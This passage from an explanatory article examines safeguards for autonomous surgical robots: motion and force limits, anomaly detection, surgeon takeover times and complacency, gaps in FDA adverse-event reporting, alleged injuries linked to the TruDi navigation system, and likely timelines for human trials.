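*Position limits* keep the instruments within a permitted space. A limit around the entry point, like the one in the rabbit operations, works well because that point hardly moves. A forbidden zone around the bile duct is much harder to maintain because the duct shifts when someone pulls on the gallbladder.

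*Force limits* stop the robot from pulling or pressing too hard. They depend on accurate measurements, but friction in the cables and at the entry port can hide the force on the tissue. Better sensors are reaching hospitals. Nordqvist reports that in September 2026 Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5.

A robot can stay within its limits on force and movement and still make a mistake. For example, wrongly clipping the main bile duct takes about the same force and movement as correctly clipping the cystic duct beside it.

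Stopping can also be dangerous. If a robot is pressing on a bleeding artery, it should hold still, but if it is burning tissue, it should switch off the current and perhaps back away. Developers have to decide in advance how the robot should respond at each step.

A third safeguard is software that detects unfamiliar situations, in which the policy is least reliable. It can reduce each image to a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from the lists for the training images. Alternatively, developers can train several policies and treat large differences between their outputs as a warning.

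The difficulty is choosing how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Software that checks every three seconds makes 600 checks in a half-hour operation. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would interrupt the surgeon six times. Cutting that to one false alarm in ten operations would require a rate of one in 6,000 checks, and a threshold that strict would also miss more real problems.

Software that flags unfamiliar scenes doesn't help when a dangerous scene looks normal. Lawrence Way and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 bile duct injuries from keyhole gallbladder removals and traced 97% to a visual illusion. The surgeon typically mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct and confidently cut it. A policy trained on recordings of surgeons could make the same mistake without triggering a warning.

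### Can a surgeon take over in time?

The remaining safeguard is the surgeon, who has to notice the problem, decide to act and regain control. This might take two seconds, in which an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second travels 20 millimetres. Scissors can close in less than one second, so a surgeon who waits to see a wrong cut will be too late to prevent it.

Supervision of irreversible steps therefore works better if the robot has to wait for approval, as STAR did in live pigs and the Seoul robot did before cutting. But a surgeon who has already approved 200 steps may stop looking carefully before approving the next one.

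Handing over control also takes time. On a da Vinci, the surgeon can't move the instruments until the hand controls line up with them. If the surgeon is at the table, someone may have to detach the robot first.

Researchers have hardly measured how quickly surgeons take over from an autonomous robot, so the best evidence comes from other fields. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a self-driving car simulator. When there was no emergency and the car asked them to take back control, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, usually longer if they had been reading. Surgeons are highly trained and would probably react faster in an emergency, but they would have to understand a more complicated scene.

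People are also poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth (1948) asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) added a picture of a gorilla to scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in them, and 20 of the radiologists didn't see the gorilla.

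Surgeons may supervise a robot less well as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in one operation in 100 and the surgeon catches 90% of these errors, so that one patient in 1,000 is harmed. Engineers then reduce the errors to one in 1,000 operations, but the surgeon becomes less attentive because errors are so rare, and catches only half of them. One patient in 2,000 is now harmed, so the robot makes a tenth as many errors but the harm to patients has only halved. These numbers are invented, but experiments with automated cockpit tasks have found that people tend to trust a reliable machine too much.

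Having one surgeon supervise several operations would help most with the shortage of surgeons, but it also adds the risk that two patients will need the surgeon at once. If each of four operations needs the surgeon 5% of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will need the surgeon simultaneously 1.4% of the time. That is about 100 seconds in two hours, long enough for serious bleeding.

### Reports of harm after approval

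American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Individual surgeons may report problems voluntarily.

In the largest analysis of adverse event reports for robotic surgery, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) examined 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Common malfunctions included pieces of broken or burnt instruments falling into the patient, electric sparks, and instruments moving when they shouldn't. From 2007 on, the rate of reported injuries and deaths was fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

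That rate is far too low to measure all harm. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in about 300 of every 100,000 keyhole gallbladder removals, and that is only one type of injury in one type of operation. The database contains mainly cases in which someone suspected the device, so an injury that everyone blames on bad luck or the surgeon's judgement never appears.

Even suspected cases are sometimes missing from the database. Michol Cooper and colleagues (2015) compared it with court records and news reports and found eight cases that companies or hospitals had reported late, incorrectly or not at all. They counted 245 deaths and injuries up to August 2012, while Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 1,500 up to the end of 2013. The extra 16 months can hardly explain a sixfold difference, so the total evidently depends on how researchers search the database and when reports arrive.

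These gaps would matter more for a robot with a learned policy. Besides the software version and the video, investigators would need to know whether the policy or the surgeon was in control. They would also need to know when a surgeon took over and prevented an injury, which hospitals have no duty to report. The robot could record all of this automatically, so regulators could require these records. Guzman and colleagues propose that makers of high-risk systems join a registry and report performance monthly.

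### Injuries linked to AI navigation

The most closely examined recent case involves a navigation system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are but does not move them. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, sold the TruDi system for sinus surgery and added machine learning to it in 2021. According to Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before that. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

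In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments inside the patient's head. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both are suing. One lawsuit alleges that the company accepted 80% accuracy as its goal for some of the new technology.

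Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but didn't design or make it.

Neither the reports nor the investigation could establish what role the AI played. The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so wider use might explain part of the rise. Publicity and lawsuits also prompt people to report. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, which makes it harder to separate the system's effect from his. He had also received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent.

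Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI medical devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems, though a recall can be for a minor fault and the AI need not be the cause.

The FDA has fewer specialists to look for such problems. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. A government spokesman replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device and is still recruiting.

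### When might a learned robot operate on people?

The SRT-H team told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that automated surgery could be tried on people within a decade. Elon Musk had predicted that April that robots would surpass the best human surgeons within about five years. Some earlier forecasts, including Peter Kim's for STAR, were too optimistic.

Whether robots already operate autonomously on patients depends on what counts as autonomous. Robots already mill bone and cut prostate tissue in patients by following a plan that a surgeon has approved. In 2017 a robot in Xi'an, China, placed two dental implants in a woman while dentists watched. None of these machines learned its movements from recordings or in simulation.

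Nobody appears to have announced a human trial of a robot that learned soft-tissue surgery in either way. Nordqvist wrote in September 2026 that surgeons still controlled the operations in hospitals. The operations that made headlines that summer, including those Cockerill (2026) described in *World First*, were on pigs, and surgeons steered the humanoid robots.

Neuralink, a well-funded company, took about four years to get from its published work on rats to permission for human trials, and three more to get approval for a pivotal trial. At that pace, SRT-H's developers would go from their 2025 result to their first patients in about 2029 and start a pivotal trial in about 2032. Both dates fit the researchers' estimate, though a single company is a weak guide. Neuralink's patients also had few other ways to control a computer, whereas anyone who needs a gallbladder removed can usually choose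 an experienced surgeon. An ethics board would probably ask for stronger evidence before letting a robot take over a step that surgeons already do well.
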